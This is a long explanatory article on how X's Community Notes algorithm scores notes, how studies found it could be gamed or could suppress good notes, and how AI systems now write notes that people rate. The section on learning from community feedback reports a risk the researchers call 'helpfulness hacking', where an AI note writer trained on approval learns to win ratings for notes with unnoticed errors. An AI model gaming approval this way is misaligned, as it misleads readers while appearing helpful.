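If the ten raters on the right had not voted, many different lines would fit the ninety approvals equally well. The fitting procedure chooses between them by adding a penalty for every nonzero value. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each position or lean, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever possible.

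With equal penalties, the best line through the ninety approvals would have an intercept of 0.8 and a lean of −0.4, which meets both conditions for display. With X's penalties, the intercept drops to 0.44 and the lean grows to −1.11, so the note fails. This assumes enough votes for the line to pass almost exactly through them. Wojcik and colleagues penalized intercepts more heavily because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

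The penalty also means that a note needs a certain number of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note. If a note has k ratings, and each contributes an average of a after allowing for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, then

intercept = a × k / (k + 8.97).

A note with an average of 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold, one with an average of 0.6 needs 18, and one with an average of 0.45 needs 72. The penalty works much like the spring in the regularized median, except that here an honest supporter can lower the score. When a note is exactly at the threshold, a Helpful rating that contributes less than 0.40, perhaps because the rater likes nearly everything, lowers the average by more than the extra rating helps.

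X has since added other models, so a note no longer has to score 0.40 in the main model to be published. Since November 2025, a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has published some notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main model, only 59.2% of the notes that X published met both of that model's conditions. The true share may differ, because the reconstruction matches X's scores only moderately well.

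### What counts as a side

A limit per bloc only restrains blocs that the algorithm can identify. X's models place viewpoints on a single line, which mostly corresponds to political left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the same basic formula to 212.9 million ratings but gave each rater and note a position on two lines. The second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations, was largely independent of the first and helped predict ratings that were not used to fit the model.

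Two conservatives who disagree about whether to trust a health agency may have the same position on the single line X uses to represent raters' viewpoints. If they do, and both approve a note about vaccines, the algorithm gives the note no credit for winning approval from people who disagree.

Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were also near neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The rest had low intercepts with either one line or two, and some may have been less helpful, so these figures don't establish that X should have published them.

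Adding lines also has risks. *Gaming Consensus* warns that an algorithm with more lines might reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for a certain tone or sense of humour. When Wojcik and colleagues tried a second line on about 7,000 notes in 2022, it reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. The case for a second line is stronger now that the dataset is much larger, but someone still has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge.

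### Limits added to the formula

Laprevotte points out that bridging has no formal guarantee like those of the Influence Limiter and Mehestan. X therefore relies on additional checks. *Gaming Consensus*, by Stanford researchers and members of X's team, describes several of them.

A note needs at least four Helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of the neutral position. This per-bloc limit prevents one person from speaking for an entire side. Without it, ninety approvals on the left and one on the right would put the line in the example at 1.

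The rule is harder to satisfy where there are few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the gap came from a shortage of raters rather than from Greek speakers disagreeing more.

X recalculates each note's intercept after leaving out the 0.1% of raters who rate the most. If the new score is too low, the note has to wait for more ratings. This acts as a per-person limit because it prevents a few very active accounts from getting a note a high enough score by themselves. Among the 1.07 million raters whom Andreou and Sirivianos studied, 0.1% would be about 1,070 people. Some of them are probably X's most dedicated honest volunteers. Their ratings still count in the main score, so the check reduces their influence less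 than excluding them would.

X also looks for accounts whose ratings are unusually similar. It may discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes change most. This limits the influence of each bloc, where a bloc is a much smaller group than a political side. A group becomes easier to detect if it uses the same accounts on one target after another, but friends who follow the same topics and honestly agree can leave a similar pattern.

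**Contributor scores.** X limits individual raters by excluding those with poor records from the final calculation. According to an older edition of X's Community Notes guide, *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a person's ratings count only if they have made at least 10 ratings and at least 66% of their eligible ratings match the status the notes eventually received. A rating is eligible only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and, for all but the oldest notes, before the note first received a Helpful or Not Helpful status. Otherwise, people could build a good record by copying known results.

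The guide adds a penalty for endorsing abuse. Rating a note Helpful when other raters strongly agree that it is harassment cancels ten successful ratings. Someone with 18 successful ratings out of 20 would fall from 90% to 40% after one such rating and lose their influence. People who also write notes must have at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. In 2022, the filters for raters and authors together removed about half of all raters and half of all ratings.

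Unlike the Influence Limiter, this filter mostly just admits or excludes raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) observes that once the model has accounted for viewpoint, all raters who pass the filter have equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality, however good their judgment is.

The standard is also circular, because raters qualify by agreeing with results that the algorithm produced from other raters' votes. This test is reasonable when the consensus is usually right, but it excludes people who regularly notice errors that both sides miss.

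Most ratings come from people who chose to rate a particular note, so an organised group can target one. X therefore also asks randomly selected contributors to rate notes, and labels their ratings "population_sampled" in its public data. The population-sample filter recalculates a note's score from these ratings alone. If the result differs from the score based on all ratings by more than a set amount, X doesn't display the note as Helpful. Everyone can still rate any note.

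This is close to a limit on the whole crowd, except that the reference point is a random sample of contributors instead of an expert. It makes fake accounts much less useful because their owner can't choose which notes they are asked to rate. If X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every one that got into the sample. Ratings of a note on a specialised subject could be less accurate, though, if the people who sought it out understood the subject better than the people X sampled.

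The random ratings also provide a check on the whole system. Laprevotte examined notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026 and that had at least three ratings from the random sample. Counting only Helpful and Not Helpful ratings, 90.8% of the random ratings on these notes were Helpful. Self-selected enthusiasts therefore don't seem to be responsible for most published notes. The test is not fully independent, because X had already used some of the same ratings to decide what to publish.

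### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States, in which outside organisations assessed posts, with Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In a November 2025 request for advice, Meta told the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content policies, that it had initially built the system from X's open-source algorithm.

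Meta's algorithm combines two measures. "Helpfulness" is the number of Helpful ratings from contributors with enough rating history, and "consensus" is whether those ratings come from people who have disagreed before. Meta publishes a note if the combined score passes an undisclosed threshold. X's code and ratings are public, whereas Laprevotte describes Meta's current algorithm as closed-source. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to calculate how to move a note over the threshold, but it prevents outsiders from testing the system as Laprevotte, and Andreou and Sirivianos, tested X's.

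Meta applies more of its limits when people sign up. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account in good standing that is more than six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. When Meta wrote to the Board, it was admitting people gradually and at random from a waiting list, so a group that signed up together could not count on being admitted together.

Meta's rating form is simpler than X's. It offers only "helpful" and "not helpful", and contributors can't change a rating later. A person's ratings start to count after the tenth, according to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026. The author of a post can ask for another review of a published note. Different contributors then rate it, and Meta takes it down if they agree that it isn't helpful. As on X, a note's status locks after two weeks, but Meta counts them from publication.

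Meta is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where its fact-checking programme continues. Meta told the Oversight Board that some countries may not have the kind of disagreement the algorithm needs. In some, people may disagree less than in the United States, and in others the main divisions may be ethnic rather than political. An algorithm that learns the sides from past ratings could adapt to a different division, but if it found no clear division, requiring agreement across sides would have little effect.

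### The editorial judgment that remains

No editor at X decides whether a particular note is true, but the system's designers made choices that affect every note and don't follow from the votes. They set the threshold at 0.40, placed viewpoints on a single line, and let four ratings represent a side.

X also revises its rules. In March 2025, it increased the maximum wait before display from 30 minutes to 180 for notes that a statistical model predicted would lose their Helpful status. It also allowed the model to delay up to 60% of the notes that would eventually settle as Helpful, up from 25%. This gave opponents of a note more time to rate it, but left more misleading posts uncorrected in the meantime. According to Laprevotte, the maximum wait is now 60 minutes. X publishes such changes, and in 2024 it invited outsiders to suggest alternative scoring methods, but its staff still developed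 the core algorithm internally.

Meta still makes some decisions about individual notes and posts itself. It removes notes that break its content rules. It also removes false posts that expert partners consider likely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, whatever contributors think of them.

Professional fact-checkers also influence the notes, because contributors cite their work. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity that opposes the closure of Meta's programme, told the Oversight Board that fact-checks are the third most common type of source in notes proposed on X, and that notes citing them get published faster. If ending programmes like Meta's leads to fewer fact-checks, contributors will have less evidence to cite.

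## Manipulation and suppressed notes in Community Notes

Bridging can fail in two ways. Accounts that pretend to disagree with each other can get a bad note displayed, and raters on one side can keep a good note hidden by refusing to approve it. The second failure can happen without an attacker if honest partisans reject whatever the other side writes.

### The price of a false consensus

*Gaming Consensus* deals with the first failure. One person can use several accounts to fake diverse viewpoints, because the algorithm infers raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings. The researchers tested what this could achieve on a copy of the system, using X's public data from January 2025 (126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes). They manipulated no notes on the live site.

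They took notes less than two weeks old, whose status had not yet locked, and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each note's score over the display threshold of 0.40. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | Viewpoints the simulated accounts reached | Full range of viewpoints on X |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated Not Helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
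| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure, 10.7% of below-median notes, is based on the assumption that an attacker's accounts can take positions as extreme as those of real raters, from −1 to 1. The simulated accounts reached only −0.4 and 0.4, and with those positions the figure is 7.0%.

Each row of the table includes the rows above it. Subtracting the lowest quarter from the lower half shows that an attacker could promote about a fifth of the notes in the second-lowest quarter, compared with 1% in the lowest. Many middling notes were therefore vulnerable, but almost none that raters had clearly rejected. A low score doesn't mean that a note is false, and some of these notes may have been accurate but a few approvals short.

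The researchers estimate that moving one note costs about $30.50. Ten accounts need ten phone numbers, at $3 a month each on a cheap prepaid plan, and the time to submit ten ratings is worth about 50 cents at California's minimum wage. The estimate excludes the work of giving each account a rating history. In the simulation, every account rated 100 notes beforehand, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same five cents a rating. An attacker could spread that expense over many notes by reusing the accounts.

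The population-sample filter, which X deployed as a result of the study, would raise this cost about a hundredfold if X sampled 1% of contributors. An attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample, so the phone plans would cost $3,000 instead of $30. Even with 1,000 accounts, ten or more would land in the sample only slightly more than half the time.

The 10.7% and $30.50 figures are for the core model without X's other safeguards. The researchers expect the most useful of these to be the search for accounts with similar ratings. The minimum of four Helpful ratings from each side would do little, since the group already feigns both sides. A displayed note also attracts new ratings, which may take it down again. But the researchers used an approximate method to find the best ratings to add, so a better-planned attack might need fewer. The figures therefore don't give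 the price of an attack on X as it runs today, and are most useful for comparing defences.

### A rejection that raises the score

The study also found that a Not Helpful rating can, in rare cases, raise a note's score. This happens because the model fits a line to the ratings and uses the line's height at the neutral position as the score.

In the earlier example, ninety raters at −0.5 all approve a note and nobody else votes. Under X's penalties, the line slopes down from left to right, and its height at the neutral position is 0.43. If one more rater, further out on the same side at −1, rejects the note, the left end of the line drops towards that rating. Because the line must still stay close to the ninety approvals, it pivots and its right end rises, which raises the height at the neutral position to 0.50. A Helpful rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.45.

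This makes some sense, since if the ninety had approved the note only because it favoured their side, a more extreme member of that side should have liked it even more. The rejection makes the partisan explanation less likely, so the model attributes more of their approval to the note's quality. As a voting rule, though, it means that someone who honestly rates a note as bad can help it. X would still not display the note in this example, because it leans too far to one side.

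### Keeping good notes hidden

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied the opposite failure. Nobody has a list of the notes on X that truly deserve display, so the researchers simulated notes whose quality they knew. Each note had a true helpfulness and a true lean, and each rater had a viewpoint and a degree of generosity. In most tests, 10,750 raters gave 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, with the ratings spread across notes and raters as unevenly as on X. They ran X's published algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the ones it would have made from the true values.

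In tests where all raters were honest, the algorithm hid far fewer helpful notes when it had plenty of ratings. It hid only 1.3% of them in a test where each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes. When ratings were as scarce as on X, it hid about 30–40% in the most favourable conditions, more than 40% in most others, and over 80% when raters differed widely in generosity. Scarcity may not explain the whole difference, because the notes in the larger tests also varied more in quality.

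Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who behaved normally except that they marked down helpful notes with a particular lean. Once these made up about 5% of all raters, the targeted notes began to do worse than the others. At about 20%, the algorithm hid every targeted note that deserved display, while notes with the opposite lean were as likely to appear as before. When honest raters were polarised, or chose notes based on which side the notes favoured, as few as 5% bad raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

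X's filter for contributors with poor records is supposed to catch bad raters. In the simulation, it worked when there were few of them. When there were more, they changed the results the filter uses to judge everyone, so it no longer caught them. The algorithm failed completely when about 12% of the population were bad raters who marked down all helpful notes, without coordinating or choosing a side.

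These percentages are for suppressing a whole class of notes, about half of all notes on the platform. By June 2025 about 1.15 million people had rated notes on X, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. The simulation also did not model X's random sample of contributors, which would make such a campaign harder.

Blocking a single note takes far fewer people. *Gaming Consensus* found that a handful of added ratings could bring many displayed notes below the threshold, again with only the core model running. Bridging makes blocking easier in one respect, because the rule that stops a large side from forcing a note through also gives a small side something close to a veto. In the earlier example with ninety raters on one side and ten on the other, the ten could halve a note's score by rejecting it.

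People have tried to manipulate Community Notes. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), by three researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, describes an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who had claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. The influencer asked followers to vote down the note on the claim. Within an hour the note received a surge of Not Helpful ratings, and it then disappeared. Another influencer made such appeals 24 times during 2024, and half of those posts no longer carry a visible note, although it is hard to prove that the appeals were the cause. The researchers also looked for foreign influence operations in the data and found no strong evidence that any had succeeded.

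### How many notes appear, and how late

In the January 2025 data, 88.1% of notes had the status "Needs More Ratings", 4.0% were rated Not Helpful, and 7.9% were rated Helpful and therefore displayed. Since 59.7% of individual ratings were Helpful, raters' dislike of the notes does not by itself explain why so few were displayed.

The share varies with the date and the counting method. Truong and colleagues report that it peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025, while Andreou and Sirivianos's larger dataset gives 10.85%. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them at some point, but only 7.0% kept their status.

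Notes also arrive late. De la Fuente and colleagues measured a median of 15.6 hours between a post and the appearance of its note, in data from March 2024 to March 2025. Notes appeared sooner on political posts (13.2 hours) than on others (16.8 hours). *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%. X has since introduced the faster Gaussian scorer, so the delays may now be shorter.

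Few false posts get a visible note during fast-moving events. ISD collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which together had over 111 million views. Five had a visible note, and the notes took a median of 46 hours to appear. Among 50 false posts about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over a fifth had a note. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined before the November 2026 midterm elections carried no note.

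Some posts have no visible note because nobody proposed one, and changing the scoring rule would not have helped those posts. Of the hurricane posts without a visible note, half had at least one proposed note waiting for ratings. Of the posts about the shooting without a visible note, only about 15% had a proposed note.

### Good notes among the hidden ones

The number of hidden notes is a poor measure of how much useful information is lost, because many of them are inaccurate, off topic, or dispute an opinion that needs no correction, and X is right not to show them. But the good ones could matter even if they are a small share. If one in ten of the 1.63 million notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" deserved display, that would be 163,000 notes, more than the 145,000 on display.

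The most direct evidence comes from a very small sample, the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 American elections. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had displayed only two of the 25. By their judgment, at least nine of the 23 hidden notes should have been shown, and up to 14 were rightly hidden. The proportion of good notes among all hidden ones is probably different, because these were heavily rated notes on an unusually divisive subject. A larger study that Truong and colleagues cite found that 74% of the misleading posts it examined had accurate notes that never appeared. Such figures show how often good notes stay hidden, but not how many bad notes the same rule stops.

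In most of the simulation's conditions, fewer than 20% of the hidden notes were helpful, even though the algorithm hid more than 40% of all helpful notes. Both figures can hold because most notes weren't helpful. For example, suppose 36 of 100 notes are helpful and the algorithm displays 22 of them and nothing else. It then hides 14 helpful notes, which are 18% of the 78 hidden notes but 39% of the helpful ones.

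This suggests that X is right to hold back most of the notes it does, but also suppresses a large part of what its best contributors write. The exact proportions are uncertain because Truong and colleagues chose the spread of true quality to make the simulated ratings resemble real ones, and they acknowledge that other choices would have fitted as well. Their algorithm also displayed about 20% of notes, roughly twice the share on X, so either real notes are worse than the simulated ones or X's system is stricter.

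In the simulation, a note was "helpful" if its true score would pass X's own test. An accurate note that one side will never accept fails that test, so it counted as rightly hidden in the simulation, as it would for Coleman. ISD's analysts asked whether a note was accurate and needed, so they would count hiding it as a loss.

### Notes that disappear after display

Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later lost the status needed for display. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were about health or politics, or if they were attached to posts by accounts with many followers.

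Displaying a note changes who rates it. In the four hours after a note appeared, the number of ratings rose by an average of 39.3%. The increase was 89.5% for notes that eventually disappeared and 17.3% for those that lasted. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for notes that were about to disappear. But raters who had usually disagreed with the note's author became more negative, and this change was more than seven times as large for notes that disappeared as for those that lasted. These raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings around the time of display.

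Chuai and colleagues consider two explanations for why notes disappear. Wider scrutiny may expose bad notes that a few early raters let through, or partisans may vote down good notes once they see them under posts they like. To compare the two, the researchers reran the algorithm without opponents' later ratings. The scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than those of notes that had lasted. Opponents had also become more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised voting explains the disappearances better than poor quality does.

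The rerun is weaker evidence than it may seem, because leaving out the most hostile raters will raise a note's score whether or not their objections are fair. Bridging is meant to measure the opinion of people who usually disagree with the author, so a note that only the author's allies had rated before display may never have had real agreement. The result about sources is stronger evidence, though a note can cite a good source and still misrepresent it or miss the point of the post. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate personal bias from partisan disagreement or an organised campaign.

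The data also end in July 2024, and X's longer waits before displaying notes may since have reduced the number that appear and then vanish. Some good notes that would have appeared briefly will instead never appear.

### Opinions that raters keep to themselves

Since September 2022, contributors have had to rate notes in line with the final results before they can write their own. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe how this rule gives someone who expects to be outvoted a reason to rate a note the way they think others will. Counting hidden notes would not reveal the resulting loss.

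After the rule took effect, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their agreement with a note's viewpoint and the rating they gave it dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of posts whose first note ended up Helpful rose from about 6% to 20% on uncontroversial topics, but only from 6% to 13% on controversial ones. These changes are consistent with raters having learned to rate cautiously.

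The weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that raters had become fairer and were judging notes on their merits, as the designers would hope. Twitter had relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time, and in October 2022 it made notes visible to all its American users. The timing hints at strategic voting, but the study can't establish how much of the change it explains.

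### Giving better raters more weight

Two groups have proposed basing raters' influence on their records instead of weighting all raters equally. If raters with good records counted for more, notes might need fewer ratings, and fewer good notes would remain unpublished.

Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater to X's formula:

r = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

The new term, ρ_u (rho), measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint. In X's version, ρ is 1 for everyone. In the new method, a value above 1 gives a rater more influence on a note's score and a value below 1 gives them less. Suppose that, after this adjustment, eight raters with ρ = 1 each contribute 0.6 and two with ρ = 0.5 each contribute 0. If we ignore the penalties, the note scores 0.48 with equal weights and 0.56 with the new method.

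Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 election. Most raters' estimates were close to 1. The bottom 1% of raters had less than about half the normal influence, and the top 1% had at least 1.45 times the normal influence. These differences seem to be real, because when the researchers split each rater's ratings into two random halves and measured the trait separately in each, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 for raters with at least 500 ratings.

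The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the old one to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the score that the same model gave the note once more ratings had come in, so a model that quickly converged on a wrong score would also count as accurate. Goyal and colleagues therefore ran a second test on simulated notes of known quality. The new model's error was 6% lower when all the raters were good and 26% lower when 30% of them were bad. The saving in ratings was measured on notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, and it may differ for the obscure notes that make up much of the backlog.

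To test resistance to attack, the researchers formed 100 groups of real raters from one side and had each group give the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The table shows the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores on a standardised scale.

| Raters (and target notes) per group | Equal weights | Weights based on ρ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
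| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 28.9% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31.4% |

The protection was weakest against the smallest groups, probably because each attacker had at least 50 earlier ratings, and ten dishonest ones barely affect such a record. X most needs protection against these groups, because a small group attacking a few notes is the easiest kind of attack to organise.

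Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by stability instead. Their method fits X's usual model and computes each rater's variance, the average squared difference between their ratings and the model's predictions. It then fits the model again, weighting each rater by 1 divided by their variance. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2 gets four times the weight of one whose ratings differ by 0.4. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep full influence, so the method doesn't reward going along with the expected result.

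On data from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings better than X's model, with an average error 5.7% lower and a median error 28% lower. But predicting ratings well doesn't necessarily mean judging notes well. Goyal and colleagues tried a very similar weighting and found that it favoured extreme partisans, because people who vote by party are easy to predict. People who call every note helpful are also easy to predict. Moderate raters, whose views fit less neatly on a single line, lost influence.

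### Reputation as a target

When a good record brings more influence, attackers have a reason to fake one. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly for a while to raise ρ, then use that reputation to influence a few chosen notes. The same strategy is a problem for the Influence Limiter. Their model has no budget that runs out, but its penalties keep ρ close to 1, so the attacker gains little. An account in the top 1% has about 45% more influence than an ordinary account, whereas opening a second account would add 100%.

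Stability weighting gives manipulators more to gain, because a rater's weight grows without limit as their errors approach zero, unless the designer adds a cap. Scripted accounts can be more consistent than people with changing moods and mixed opinions, so a set of fake accounts could gain more influence per vote than honest raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights are the most efficient choice when everyone reports their real opinion, but they leave open how raters would behave once they knew the rule.

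The two methods also estimate raters' reliability from the crowd's own ratings, so a large enough group can corrupt both the scores and the standard by which raters are judged. X's existing filter failed this way in Truong and colleagues' simulation. Ratings from randomly chosen contributors would be a safer standard because an attacker can't volunteer to supply them, but a system would need enough of them to judge each rater.

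A designer can also choose how much influence new accounts start with. Goyal and colleagues start every account at 1, so a fake account has normal influence as soon as X begins to count its ratings. Starting at 0 would make attackers earn influence first, but new notes would take longer to score because honest newcomers would have to earn it too. Goyal and colleagues also suggest letting old ratings gradually lose importance. Attackers would then have to keep up a good record instead of building it once, but the same requirement would apply to honest volunteers who take six months off.

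## Notes written by AI and rated by people

AI systems have been able to propose notes on X since September 2025, but only people can rate the notes. The crowd therefore judges AI output directly, and developers can use its ratings to train the AI that writes the notes.

### One pool of notes, human raters

Academics and members of X's team set out the plan a few months earlier in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). They argued that people's trust in Community Notes depends more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. Large language models (LLMs) would write many notes quickly, while human writers would cover breaking news, niche subjects and posts that are hard to understand without social context. All the notes would go into one pool, where human ratings and the bridging score would determine which ones X displays.

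X announced the programme in July 2025 with the assurance "Humans still in charge", according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. An AI writer needs its own X account with a verified email address and phone number. It chooses from lists of posts that users have flagged or questioned. Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note.

The division of labour still holds in that a note can reach the public only through ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes for X, describe the system as it worked in June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the programme began, counting notes by both people and AI.

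### Learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues also proposed training AI writers on the ratings, an adaptation of RLHF that they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft. The system would then calculate a bridging score from the predicted ratings and use it as the reward.

Suppose nine tenths of raters are on the left and one tenth on the right, at equal distances from the neutral point. Draft A wins approval from 95% of the left and 35% of the right, and draft B from 75% of each. In a plain count of all raters, A gets 89% approval and B gets 75%, so training on that count would favour A. The simplified bridging formula from the ninety-rater example limits each bloc's influence and gives A 0.65 and B 0.75, so an AI trained on those scores would learn to write notes more like B.

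But the reward would not measure accuracy. If draft C had an error that neither side noticed, and 85% of each side approved of the draft, it would earn the highest reward of the three. Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to grow as models get better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim.

They also warn that AI writers might converge on one bland, inoffensive style, human writers might lose interest, and the number of notes might overwhelm the raters. Their suggested remedies include rewarding unusual approaches during training, having two AIs debate a note's merits in front of the rater, and grouping near-identical drafts so that raters see only a few distinct ones.

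### The first seven months

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), an evaluation by the free-market think tank R Street, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, or 7.4%.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Displayed, as a share of notes that reached either verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
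| Displayed, political notes only | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Displayed, notes on war and conflict only | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Median time from submission to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings received per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

The difference in speed is small enough to be due to chance. It also does not measure how long a post had been spreading before anyone submitted a note.

The display rates for AI and human notes aren't directly comparable, because AI writers worked from lists of flagged posts while people could write about any post. For example, 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and no AI notes did. That difference explains little of the gap in display rates, because even if X had displayed none of those human notes, the rate for the rest would have been only about 10.9%. Other differences in the choice of posts could matter more.

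The 88.8% success rate needs more caution because it leaves out the large majority of notes, which never received a verdict, and because a writer can raise it by deleting weak notes before raters reject them. R Street nevertheless applies each AI writer's success rate to 7,040 AI notes that had received too few ratings, and estimates that 6,193 of them would have been displayed. This assumes that the notes raters passed over were as good as the ones they chose to rate.

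Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. They gave this as a reason in 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. One AI writer, for instance, correctly identified where a meme character came from but didn't recognise that the post was a joke.

R Street acknowledges that it could not identify who ran the AI accounts, that it sorted topics by keyword, and that some of the later notes had no verdict yet. It also could not tell whether the AI label affected the ratings, or whether the notes changed what readers believed or shared.

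### Human and AI notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, dealt with some of these problems by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The machine-learning conference ICML lists a version of the study as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*

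In this comparison, X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.07% against 18.02%. The AI notes often arrived later because the writer had to wait for users to flag a post, and they received a median of 22 ratings against 51. X's formula marks down notes with few ratings, so a late note can go undisplayed even if raters like it.

Li and Bakker also looked at individual ratings, on X's scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters and those near the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes were therefore more popular overall, but had little advantage among right-leaning raters, one of the two sides whose support bridging requires.

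In a further test, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post and reran X's algorithm. The AI notes had a higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many qualified for display was too small to be reliable. The quality advantage seems real but modest, at least for this AI writer, and much smaller than R Street's display rates suggest.

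All these figures measure approval, and the study offers only indirect evidence about accuracy. Among the cited sources that an outside service rates, the AI's were somewhat more reliable than people's. Raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%).

### X as the largest writer

Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme, whereas Indicator attributed the AI accounts' influence to a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

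Miller and colleagues describe X's system, the Community Writer, which operates through several accounts. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It has no special access to the rating system, and X has published its code.

One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok, the chatbot from X's parent company, trained further on what raters had found helpful. Miller and colleagues don't say whether this training follows the method Li and colleagues proposed. X forbids outside developers from using its content to train large general-purpose models, which gives the Community Writer an advantage.

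Other models predict which posts will get a displayed note and which drafts raters will like. In June the system produced drafts in about 240,000 cases and submitted notes in about 40,000. Automated predictions of raters' opinions removed about five in six drafts before human raters, who still make the final decision, saw them.

The system also checks the ratings on its submitted notes every 60 seconds and deletes those that seem unlikely to succeed. This saves volunteers' time but gives the first raters unusual power, because three ratings can be enough to get an AI note deleted, while X needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side to display a note. A small hostile group might find these notes easier to suppress than human ones, although the deletion model takes raters' viewpoints into account and deletes notes this early only on very confident predictions.

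It is less clear whether AI is driving human writers away. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but some may have stopped trying. R Street found that people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026, so any decline must have come later.

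### Drafts that people help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which lets people help revise AI-written notes as well as rate them. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, other contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 19,146 versions, on 10,600 posts.

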